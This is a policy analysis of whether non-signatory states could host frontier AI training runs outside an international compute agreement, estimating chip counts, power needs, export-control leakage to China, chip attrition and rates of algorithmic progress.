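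Whether an outsider's share of the world's compute or its absolute number of chips matters more depends on the danger. An outsider with 1% of the world's compute probably can't get close enough to the leader to restart a race. But if 145,000 chips are enough to train a system that escapes control or helps somebody make a pathogen, that system is just as dangerous whether those chips are 1% of the world's total or 0.1%.

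## Which states could host frontier-scale training outside an agreement?

Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is 40% of an H100's full speed of about 10^15, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another. At that rate, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,900 chips.

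Reaching 40% utilization depends partly on skill, and a team that managed only 20% would need twice as many chips or twice as long. At 40%, a host willing to wait about 290 days could repeat Grok 4's training run with 50,000 chips.

A cluster of 145,000 H100s is no longer exceptional. The largest site in the world passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now has about ten times as much capacity. A state with 145,000 H100s could repeat a 2025 frontier training run, but it couldn't keep up with the leading companies of late 2026.

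### Power, money and people

Data centre announcements usually give megawatts but not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) measures sites by IT power, the power their computing hardware needs, and allows another 20% to 40% for cooling and other equipment. In a copy of Epoch's site data that Globaia (2026) published, an xAI cluster in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and some older chips needs 17.3 MW, or about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 145,000 H100-equivalents need about 220 MW, and the whole site needs 260 to 310 MW.

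The power a site needs depends heavily on the kind of chip. Judging by a cluster in Melbourne, using Nvidia's newer B300s would cut the 220 MW to about 130 MW. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China uses H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export controls, and needs 169 MW for about 32,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a host with nothing better than H20s would need about 770 MW for the same run. Losing access to the best chips therefore makes an outsider's site larger, more expensive and easier to spot, even if the outsider can still buy weaker ones.

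A 300 MW site running for 100 days would use about 0.7 terawatt-hours, which is not a lot of electricity for most countries. It is about 0.4% of the 173 terawatt-hours or so that the UAE used in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Getting 300 MW to one site quickly is harder.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a large data centre takes from approval to running its first chips. The UAE was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, the UK at 34, South Korea at 40 and Germany at 42. These figures exclude planning work before approval, and the UAE figure also excludes delays from the war with Iran. They are for ordinary commercial projects, and a government in a hurry might build faster. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, running after 13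 months. An agreement meant to last more than two or three years would therefore have to account for states that have no large cluster today, if they can get chips.

Epoch's cost estimates imply that a site with 145,000 H100-equivalents of B300s would cost about $5 billion, which many governments could afford if they thought it important. Few have spent on that scale so far. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes roughly 90% of disclosed government-led investment in national AI to the ten largest spenders, with the UAE and Japan alone accounting for nearly two-thirds.

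Frontier-scale training needs engineers to keep the site running and researchers to design the training run. A host country can train the engineers. DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company, plans to train more than 1,000 in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to TechNode Global. Experienced researchers are much scarcer, but they can rent the cluster from another continent, so a country with almost no AI researchers could still be a haven for frontier training.

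### Ten possible hosts

The best evidence for Malaysia and the UAE comes from Epoch's records of one site in each country, *DayOne Nusajaya* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which rely partly on satellite images. The evidence for other countries is thinner. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives a total for known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) counts the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. The evidence for Saudi Arabia is a list of planned projects from Informa Connect, an events company.

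| State | Latest evidence of AI capacity | Enough for a run like Grok 4's in 100 days? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 282,000 H100-equivalents at one site in January 2026, probably 584,000 since October | Yes | Epoch AI |
| UAE | Nothing running at Stargate UAE in mid-November 2026; 253,000 due in December | Probably soon | Epoch AI |
| Saudi Arabia | Two sites of about 100 MW each, due by mid-2026 but not confirmed | Unclear | Informa Connect |
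| France, Japan, UK | 79,000 in October 2025, together with Germany, Italy and Canada | No, on that count | Abecassis and colleagues |
| South Korea | No major cluster publicly known in June 2026 | No, on that evidence | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| India | AI chips for rent in three cloud regions in 2023 | Unknown | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Israel | AI chips for rent in one cloud region in 2023 | Unknown | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
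| Russia | None of the six companies' cloud regions in 2023 | Unknown | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

The lower rows mostly show how little data anyone has published. A count of American and Chinese cloud companies would miss a cluster owned by the Russian government. The 79,000 is probably far too low, because the list behind it included only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the United States when companies had sold close to 20 million worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a looser upper bound for Europe, where all the major reported sites together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. That still allows for several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, spread over many countries.

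Such findings also become outdated quickly. The same three researchers wrote in June that Australia had no publicly known major AI cluster. By August, Epoch estimates, the Melbourne site was running about 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in ten months.

Malaysia changed even faster. In October 2023 it had only one cloud region with AI chips, and the chips were a 2017 model. If Epoch is right about the buildings DayOne finished this autumn, one site in Johor could now do a run like Grok 4's in 25 days. Epoch inferred their completion from April images, but the 282,000 H100-equivalents already there in January would be enough to do such a run within 100 days.

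Johor, in Malaysia, got its data centres partly because neighbouring Singapore restricted building them. Singapore imposed a moratorium in 2019 because data centres were using 7% of its electricity and a great deal of water. Investors went to Malaysia, where land was cheap and the government was eager to have them, according to Fortune (2025). The move still met Singapore's goal of saving its own power and water. But a state that restricted training because it feared an uncontrollable AI system would gain very little if the training moved across the border.

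The UAE is probably the next to pass the mark. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports a statement by the country's ambassador to the United States in May 2026 that the first advanced chips had arrived. Stargate UAE, a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI and other foreign partners, should start with 200 MW. Epoch expects it to reach a full gigawatt in early 2028, with about two million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now. But Epoch's latest image of the site is a year old, and The National reported in October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

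In Saudi Arabia, a site that used all of its 100 MW for B300s would hold the equivalent of about 113,000 H100s and take around four months to complete the run. HUMAIN, the state-backed company behind both Saudi sites, plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

At lower thresholds, many more states qualify. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If they work about as fast as H100s, Jupiter could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in under two weeks and a 10^24 FLOP run, MIRI's prohibition threshold, in a little over a day. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found AI chips for rent in 30 countries as early as 2023. They didn't learn how many chips each region had, and their interviewees warned that some had very few. But a 10^24 FLOP run needs only 290 H100s and less than half a megawatt, so dozens of states could probably host one.

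### Where the chips are and who controls them

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the chips on their territory. Those in the "Compute North" have chips suited to training, those in the "Compute South" have older ones better suited to running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no public cloud chips. They start from territory because a government can send officials into a building on its own soil, whereas its orders about a building abroad are hard to enforce and other governments may contest them. On this view, a country outside the agreement decides what happens in the data centres it hosts.

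But a state can also claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined how far that authority would reach, using public information on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate or would operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share was 56% by value.

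The true share may be higher, because the team found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total. If the United States joined an agreement, American law would give it a claim over roughly half of the investment in data centres abroad, including in countries that had refused to sign. Richardson and colleagues stress that this is only a legal basis for acting. Whether an operator obeys the US government or the host government depends on which can do it more damage, and the host controls the land, the power supply and the police.

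The Johor site is in Malaysia, is run by a company based in Singapore, and uses American-designed chips. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips. In the Malaysian market, DayOne has worked with the American company Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to the trade site BeBeez. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that Chinese and American cloud companies have set up near each other in the area. An agreement that included both the United States and China would probably bind many of Johor's customers even if Malaysia stayed out. One without China would not bar Chinese customers from training there.

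In Abu Dhabi, G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, but the US government decides how many can be imported. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a deal that President Trump announced in May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If all were B300s, a year's supply would be equivalent to about 1.26 million H100s, nearly nine times what Grok 4's training run would need. The UAE's ambassador said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging.

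That dependence gives the United States a great deal of leverage over future deliveries but much less over chips that have already arrived. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, told Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that Washington could withdraw export licences, but that Gulf states could respond by freezing payments, turning to Chinese suppliers or trying to seize the chips. The 253,000 H100-equivalents due at Stargate UAE in December could complete a training run like Grok 4's in 57 days. A government that seized them would still have to find people able to do the training and would get no replacements for failed chips, but it would need to manage for only about two months.

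The candidates with the most chips are therefore also among the most exposed to American pressure, because they needed American permission to buy them. Russia has less reason to care what Washington thinks, but American export controls stop it from legally buying the best chips. None of the ten states is known to have both a large cluster and the freedom to replace it. This is the best evidence that a small agreement could hold, at least for runs as large as Grok 4's. Such an agreement would depend on the United States joining and being willing to use its leverage, which shrinks with every shipment of chips.

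### Why Washington worries about sites abroad

American security analysts worry about overseas data centres for reasons of their own, mostly to do with China, and several of those reasons bear on an agreement too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists four kinds of risk:

- Spies or insiders could steal the weights of a model.
- The host's law could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates.
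- The United States could come to depend on the host and lose bargaining power.
- An enemy could attack the site.

Theft matters most for the question of havens because a state that steals a model doesn't have to train one. Konstantin Pilz, who studies semiconductors, told Transformer, an AI news site, that China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies can do less there to prevent it. He also said a Gulf state could rent its chips to Chinese developers or train models for them. An agreement that let members train abroad under licence would face the same problems with any host that had not signed.

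Egan wants to keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and to offer other partners smaller amounts of computing power. This would preserve the American lead but do less to prevent safe havens, because the amount that counts as small grows as the frontier advances. The two million H100-equivalents planned for Abu Dhabi may look modest next to American sites in 2028, but they could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week.

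Iranian strikes have already shown how vulnerable these sites are. In March 2026 they damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a target. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning its planned five-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate is the first phase, as a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. Each site would need its own grid connection and cooling, and splitting a cluster can slow a large training run. A state that hosted forbidden training would have similar reasons to disperse and bury its chips, and would face the same drawbacks.

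### Could mid-sized powers build a frontier model together?

In a plan that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to write, Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling the resources of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some chips but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They claim that a partnership of such countries "can feasibly produce frontier AI models". They want these countries to depend less on American and Chinese companies and to develop AI responsibly, not to create a haven, and one co-author, Yoshua Bengio, has campaigned for international limits. But if the claim is right, states with no frontier developer today could together train frontier models, and an agreement between the United States and China would not bind them.

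They expect the hardware for a leading cluster to cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and a single leading training run to cost $6.6 billion. They think no bridge power could sustain such a programme alone without something like a war economy, but that several together could. This is compatible with the $5 billion estimate above, which covers a site able to repeat one run from 2025. Keeping up takes a new and larger cluster every year or so, plus chips for experiments. According to Epoch AI, research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

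The evidence on hardware is weaker than the claim. The European part of the plan relies on having five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that, as of June 2026, the European Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. If their estimates of construction time are right, 2029 looks more realistic. The partners could also train one model across data centres in several countries, though Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated clusters would keep some advantage.

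They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left long ago for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to come home. Good salaries and a public mission might attract some, but American companies can outbid most governments.

They argue more persuasively that a partnership doesn't have to match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France built models somewhat below the frontier for much less money. A group of states outside the agreement that could do the same would be too far behind to win a race, but it might still train a system dangerous enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

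The partnership would also need a supply of chips. Abecassis and colleagues write in their notes that sufficient computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs", and that their plan assumes continued access to them. That may be a safe assumption as long as the US government approves of the project, since most of their bridge powers are American allies. But if the United States had joined an agreement that the partnership rejected, it could end the sales, leaving the partners with the chips they already had and whatever they could rent, buy from resellers or smuggle in.

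## How do chips and rented computing power reach states outside the rules?

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China. These export controls are the closest thing yet to a test of whether suppliers can deny compute to an outsider. China is unusually capable, with plenty of money and engineers and its own chip industry, so a smaller holdout would probably do worse against the same controls. But the US government has changed its mind several times about how much to deny China, which makes the results harder to interpret.

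### The record since 2022

The first controls date from October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reinforced them a year later. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to both buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

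In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top, China and other states under American arms embargoes at the bottom, and most of the world in between. It would also have controlled the weights of some models. It came nearer than any other American rule to addressing safe havens, because it limited what third countries could accumulate. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

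Trump negotiated with individual governments instead. The deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year came the same month. The Diffusion Rule would have set a Gulf state's chip allowance by its tier, but the allowance now depends on the state's relations with the White House.

The United States then loosened its chip controls on China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: exports to China could not exceed half of what a company shipped to American customers for domestic use, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. The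 United States never approved sales to China of Blackwell chips, the more powerful generation that followed.

Beijing was then the main obstacle to H200 deliveries, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. By July 2026 more buyers had American licences, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers later rose, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but the company stopped shipping them in November without explaining why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that stockpile is roughly four times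 what Grok 4's training run would need.

### The rule on rented compute

Before November 2026, a seller needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

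Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts that amount to about 760 H100s. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security will presume that the seller knew who those customers were, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American-linked buyers. Advanced chips going to the UAE need a licence too, except in deals among preapproved companies. The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule.

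MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs that reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 760 H100s, which is tiny by frontier standards, could complete a run of that size in about 38 days. Enforcing limits that strict would require monitoring much smaller customers than the Commerce Department does.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Those that carry on without it will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips, but it would be much less of one to a government that already had enough chips for the training run it wanted.

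The rule may also be open to legal challenge. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to restricted technology, but the Senate had not acted by mid-November, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority, so a company could argue that the rule exceeds the authority BIS already has.

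Enforcement is also uncertain. The rule appeared during a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. A week later, ChinaTalk reports, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring him back, although Huang had been the loudest advocate of selling to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that Washington will end up somewhere between enforcing its chip controls robustly and trading them away in negotiations with Beijing.

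### How much gets through

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 from all sources, including chips abroad, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Nearly a quarter of the supply is rented capacity abroad and another fifth is smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That comes to roughly 1 million H100-equivalents rented and 0.9 million smuggled.

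The rental figure has some independent support. ChinaTalk estimated that rented compute made up about a fifth of China's total in November, and a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The rented chips in those large clusters came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk relied partly on Epoch AI's records of data centres whose tenants are probably Chinese, and found that capacity at such sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

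Identifying the tenants takes some guesswork. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. In April, using an earlier model, the same analysts estimated that rented compute made up more than a third of China's total. They describe the new numbers as illustrative, and such a large revision within seven months is a good reason to treat them that way.

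The smuggling estimate is less certain because satellite photos of a data centre can't show how its chips were bought. But even if the estimate is three times too high, Chinese companies would have about 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, twice what Grok 4's training run would need.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined weights that Chinese developers had published and found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four companies. If his analysis is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, because the US government has never approved Blackwell sales to China. The analysis doesn't show which they did or how many chips they used.

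Court cases reveal individual networks, but not how many chips get through in total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with conspiracy, according to HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That would buy about 240,000 H100s at the price MIRI's team used, about $31,000 a chip. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally and says it has cooperated with inspections. No court has established how many of its chips, if any, went to China.

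Rented and smuggled chips together give Chinese companies about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, thirteen times what Grok 4's training run would need. US export controls may still have done much of what Washington wanted. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Chinese developers constantly complain of shortages. Some of that gap reflects lower revenue, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But an agreement to limit dangerous training would have to keep outsiders below a fixed amount of compute, and by that standard the controls on China failed long ago.

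### What happens when the renting stops

ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the new rule stops will put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping roughly half of China's rented compute. The delay in what Chinese models can do may be shorter than the delay in compute.

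Developers expect the rule to affect them sooner. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) reports that Zhipu's next model is already late and that the rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot, which releases a major model about every six months, could need more than a year for each one if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba, whose cloud business is growing fast, warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. These effects of the rule are all predictions, and the largest companies have stockpiles to draw on.

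The rule also has a large exemption, which lets companies use compute without a licence if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and videos. BIS will decide how broadly to interpret this exemption. If ByteDance is DayOne's main customer, a broad interpretation could let the Chinese company keep using much of the capacity in Johor.

Even if the rule worked perfectly and Chinese companies left Johor, the chips would still be there. DayOne's Nusajaya site, which has 584,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's estimate, would need new customers, and they might come from anywhere. Controls on renting target particular users, so they do little to stop a country from becoming a haven for others. An agreement meant to prevent havens would have to cover data centers as well as their customers.

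Conversely, counting only the countries that have one big cluster understates the number of possible hosts, because a developer can spread a training run over sites in several countries, though this makes the run slower and more expensive. If three countries had 50,000 H100-equivalents each, none could repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days, but a developer renting in all three would have about enough compute, before allowing for the slowdown and extra expense. BIS has already encountered this problem, and its rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one.

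### China as a second supplier

Controls on American chips would matter less to a state outside the rules that could buy chips from China. China currently has few to spare because Huawei produces much less than Nvidia. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027.

The chips are also inferior. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and up to 286 MW of power for AI hardware, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). If the hardware uses all of that power, each H100-equivalent needs about 3.5 kilowatts, compared with about 1.5 for Nvidia's H100s and 0.9 for its B300s. China has abundant electricity and can tolerate this, but a small country might struggle to find that much power in one place. Even Horinger, one of China's largest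 AI data centres, would take about six months to repeat Grok 4's training run.

Memory remains the tightest constraint. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. China also depends on foreign factories to make some of the chips its companies design. After the November rule tightened the conditions for making these chips, TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, the Financial Times reported.

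Huawei is nevertheless making progress. It says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The Institute for Progress expects China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If American designs provide 65% of that, other designs would provide about 3.1 million.

A large Chinese export business would take chips from domestic developers who want them badly. Alibaba's chief executive expects his company's shortage of computing power to get worse over the next two years. But 145,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 5% of those 3.1 million, so Beijing could equip one friendly government for a Grok 4-sized run if it thought this worthwhile, although it couldn't yet replace Nvidia as a supplier to the world. This route would close along with the others if China joined an agreement. Otherwise, members would have to allow for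 the possibility that a holdout without American chips had Chinese ones.

### How long existing chips stay useful

Once supply is cut off, an outsider will keep using the chips it already has. Leading chips drop out of frontier training after about four years, but mainly because better ones replace them. Electricity is a small part of the outsider's costs. At ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, powering a 300 MW site for 100 days costs about $70 million, while the H100s for Grok 4's run would cost $4.5 billion.

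The limit is then how fast the chips break. If a fraction f of them fails every year and the owner can't replace any, the number left after t years is

N = N₀(1 − f)ᵗ

where N₀ is the number at the start. The table shows how long three sites from the previous section would keep the 145,000 H100-equivalents needed to repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days. The failure rates are invented, and the higher one allows for a site that has lost its supply of spare parts and outside technicians.

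| Site | H100-equivalents at the start | Years until 145,000 remain, if 10% fail each year | Years, if 30% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 253,000 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 584,000 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| Stargate UAE, as planned for 2028 | 2,000,000 | 24.9 | 7.4 |

Even then the site would still be usable. With half of the 145,000 chips left, the same run would take 200 days. A supply cutoff therefore works best on a country that has only just begun to build, and it would be much less effective if the members of an agreement waited until a host had finished.

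The table also assumes that the run always needs the same amount of compute. If better methods cut that amount by a fraction g each year, the outsider needs fewer chips over time, and its ability to do the run never declines as long as g is at least as large as f, the fraction of chips that fail each year. If 10% of chips fail each year, a 10% annual cut in the compute needed is enough to keep a cut-off site as dangerous as it was on the day supplies stopped.

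## How fast does dangerous capability come within reach of outsiders?

The compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling much faster than chips break. The best-known estimate is a threefold fall every year. At that rate, a site that lost 30% of its chips a year and never replaced them could still train as if its computing power had roughly doubled each year (0.7 × 3 = 2.1). But the site would have to learn about the better methods, and the factor of three is disputed, with other estimates as high as 60.

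### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, which people usually round to 3×.

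They studied only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the answer also depends on the choice of test. If the target score is easy, early models could have reached it with a bit more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If it is hard, early models would have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

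Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives exp(1.77), or about 6× a year.

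A small change in k changes this result a lot, and k could be estimated from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. The three generations of Llama, taken separately, gave 5×, 4× and 20×. With statistical error included, the range was 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he measured how fast the smallest training run that reached each of a dozen levels of ability shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level was almost 60×. He expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 200×.

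### Why the estimates differ

The studies partly measure different things. Scher distinguishes how fast others can repeat an achievement with less compute (catch-up progress) from how fast better methods alone would improve the best models (frontier progress). Catch-up can be faster because followers know the achievement is possible and can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

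Catch-up progress helps outsiders copy an existing model. The slower frontier rate is probably a better guide to how quickly they could build something nobody has built, because they would have no such model to learn from.

Scher's estimates are also noisy. The rates for single levels of ability ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. One commenter objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the estimate too high, arguing that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. Yet Scher and the commenter made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher expected the compute needed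 to match a leading DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and the commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold.

Anson Ho, lead author on the 3× and 6× studies, has moved in the same direction. In the Epoch AI article he guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A rate much below 3× is hard to defend for recent years, but nobody has established the number more precisely than that.

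### How long would a 500-fold fall take?

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, the size of Grok 4's training run. MIRI's draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed must fall 500-fold before a permitted run could reach the capability. If it falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 500 / ln g years.

| Fall per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | H100s needed for 100 days, one year from now | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
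|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 5.7 | 48,000 | 8.3 |
| 6× (many tests combined) | 3.5 | 24,000 | 5.1 |
| 16× (catch-up, median) | 2.2 | 9,100 | 3.3 |
| 60× (catch-up, weighted average) | 1.5 | 2,400 | 2.2 |

The last column uses the largest group of chips that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring, and it also allows 100 days for the run. The table makes four assumptions:

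- The rate stays constant, even though an agreement might slow research.
- The outsider learns each new method as soon as anyone has it.
- The capability really does need 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the best methods available today.
- The outsider uses H100s at 40% of full speed and never gets better chips.

The third assumption excludes much of what Grok 4 can do. In Scher's wider dataset, Grok 4 was the first model to score 65 on an index of ten tests, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached the same score twelve weeks later with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/130 of Grok 4's compute. Methods can't have improved that much in twelve weeks, so Grok 4 probably used far more compute than its score required, and DeepSeek may have trained partly on other models' outputs.

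For the capabilities that index measures, most of the 500-fold fall had therefore happened by September 2025. Even at 3× a year, the rest would be complete by about now. Test scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help make a pathogen or escape control, so this doesn't prove that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is already dangerous. But the largest training run that achieved a capability may have used far more compute than an outsider would need to reproduce it.

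Lowering a compute threshold as methods improve works only until dangerous runs fit on clusters too small to monitor. Limits on compute would probably be unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough for such a run, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would soon become too low to enforce by monitoring. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half years to give the same protection.

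### Leaders usually meet a danger first

Better methods help the leading developers too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine better methods and cheaper chips into one quantity, the performance that a given investment in compute can buy. As it rises, it has two effects:

- The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
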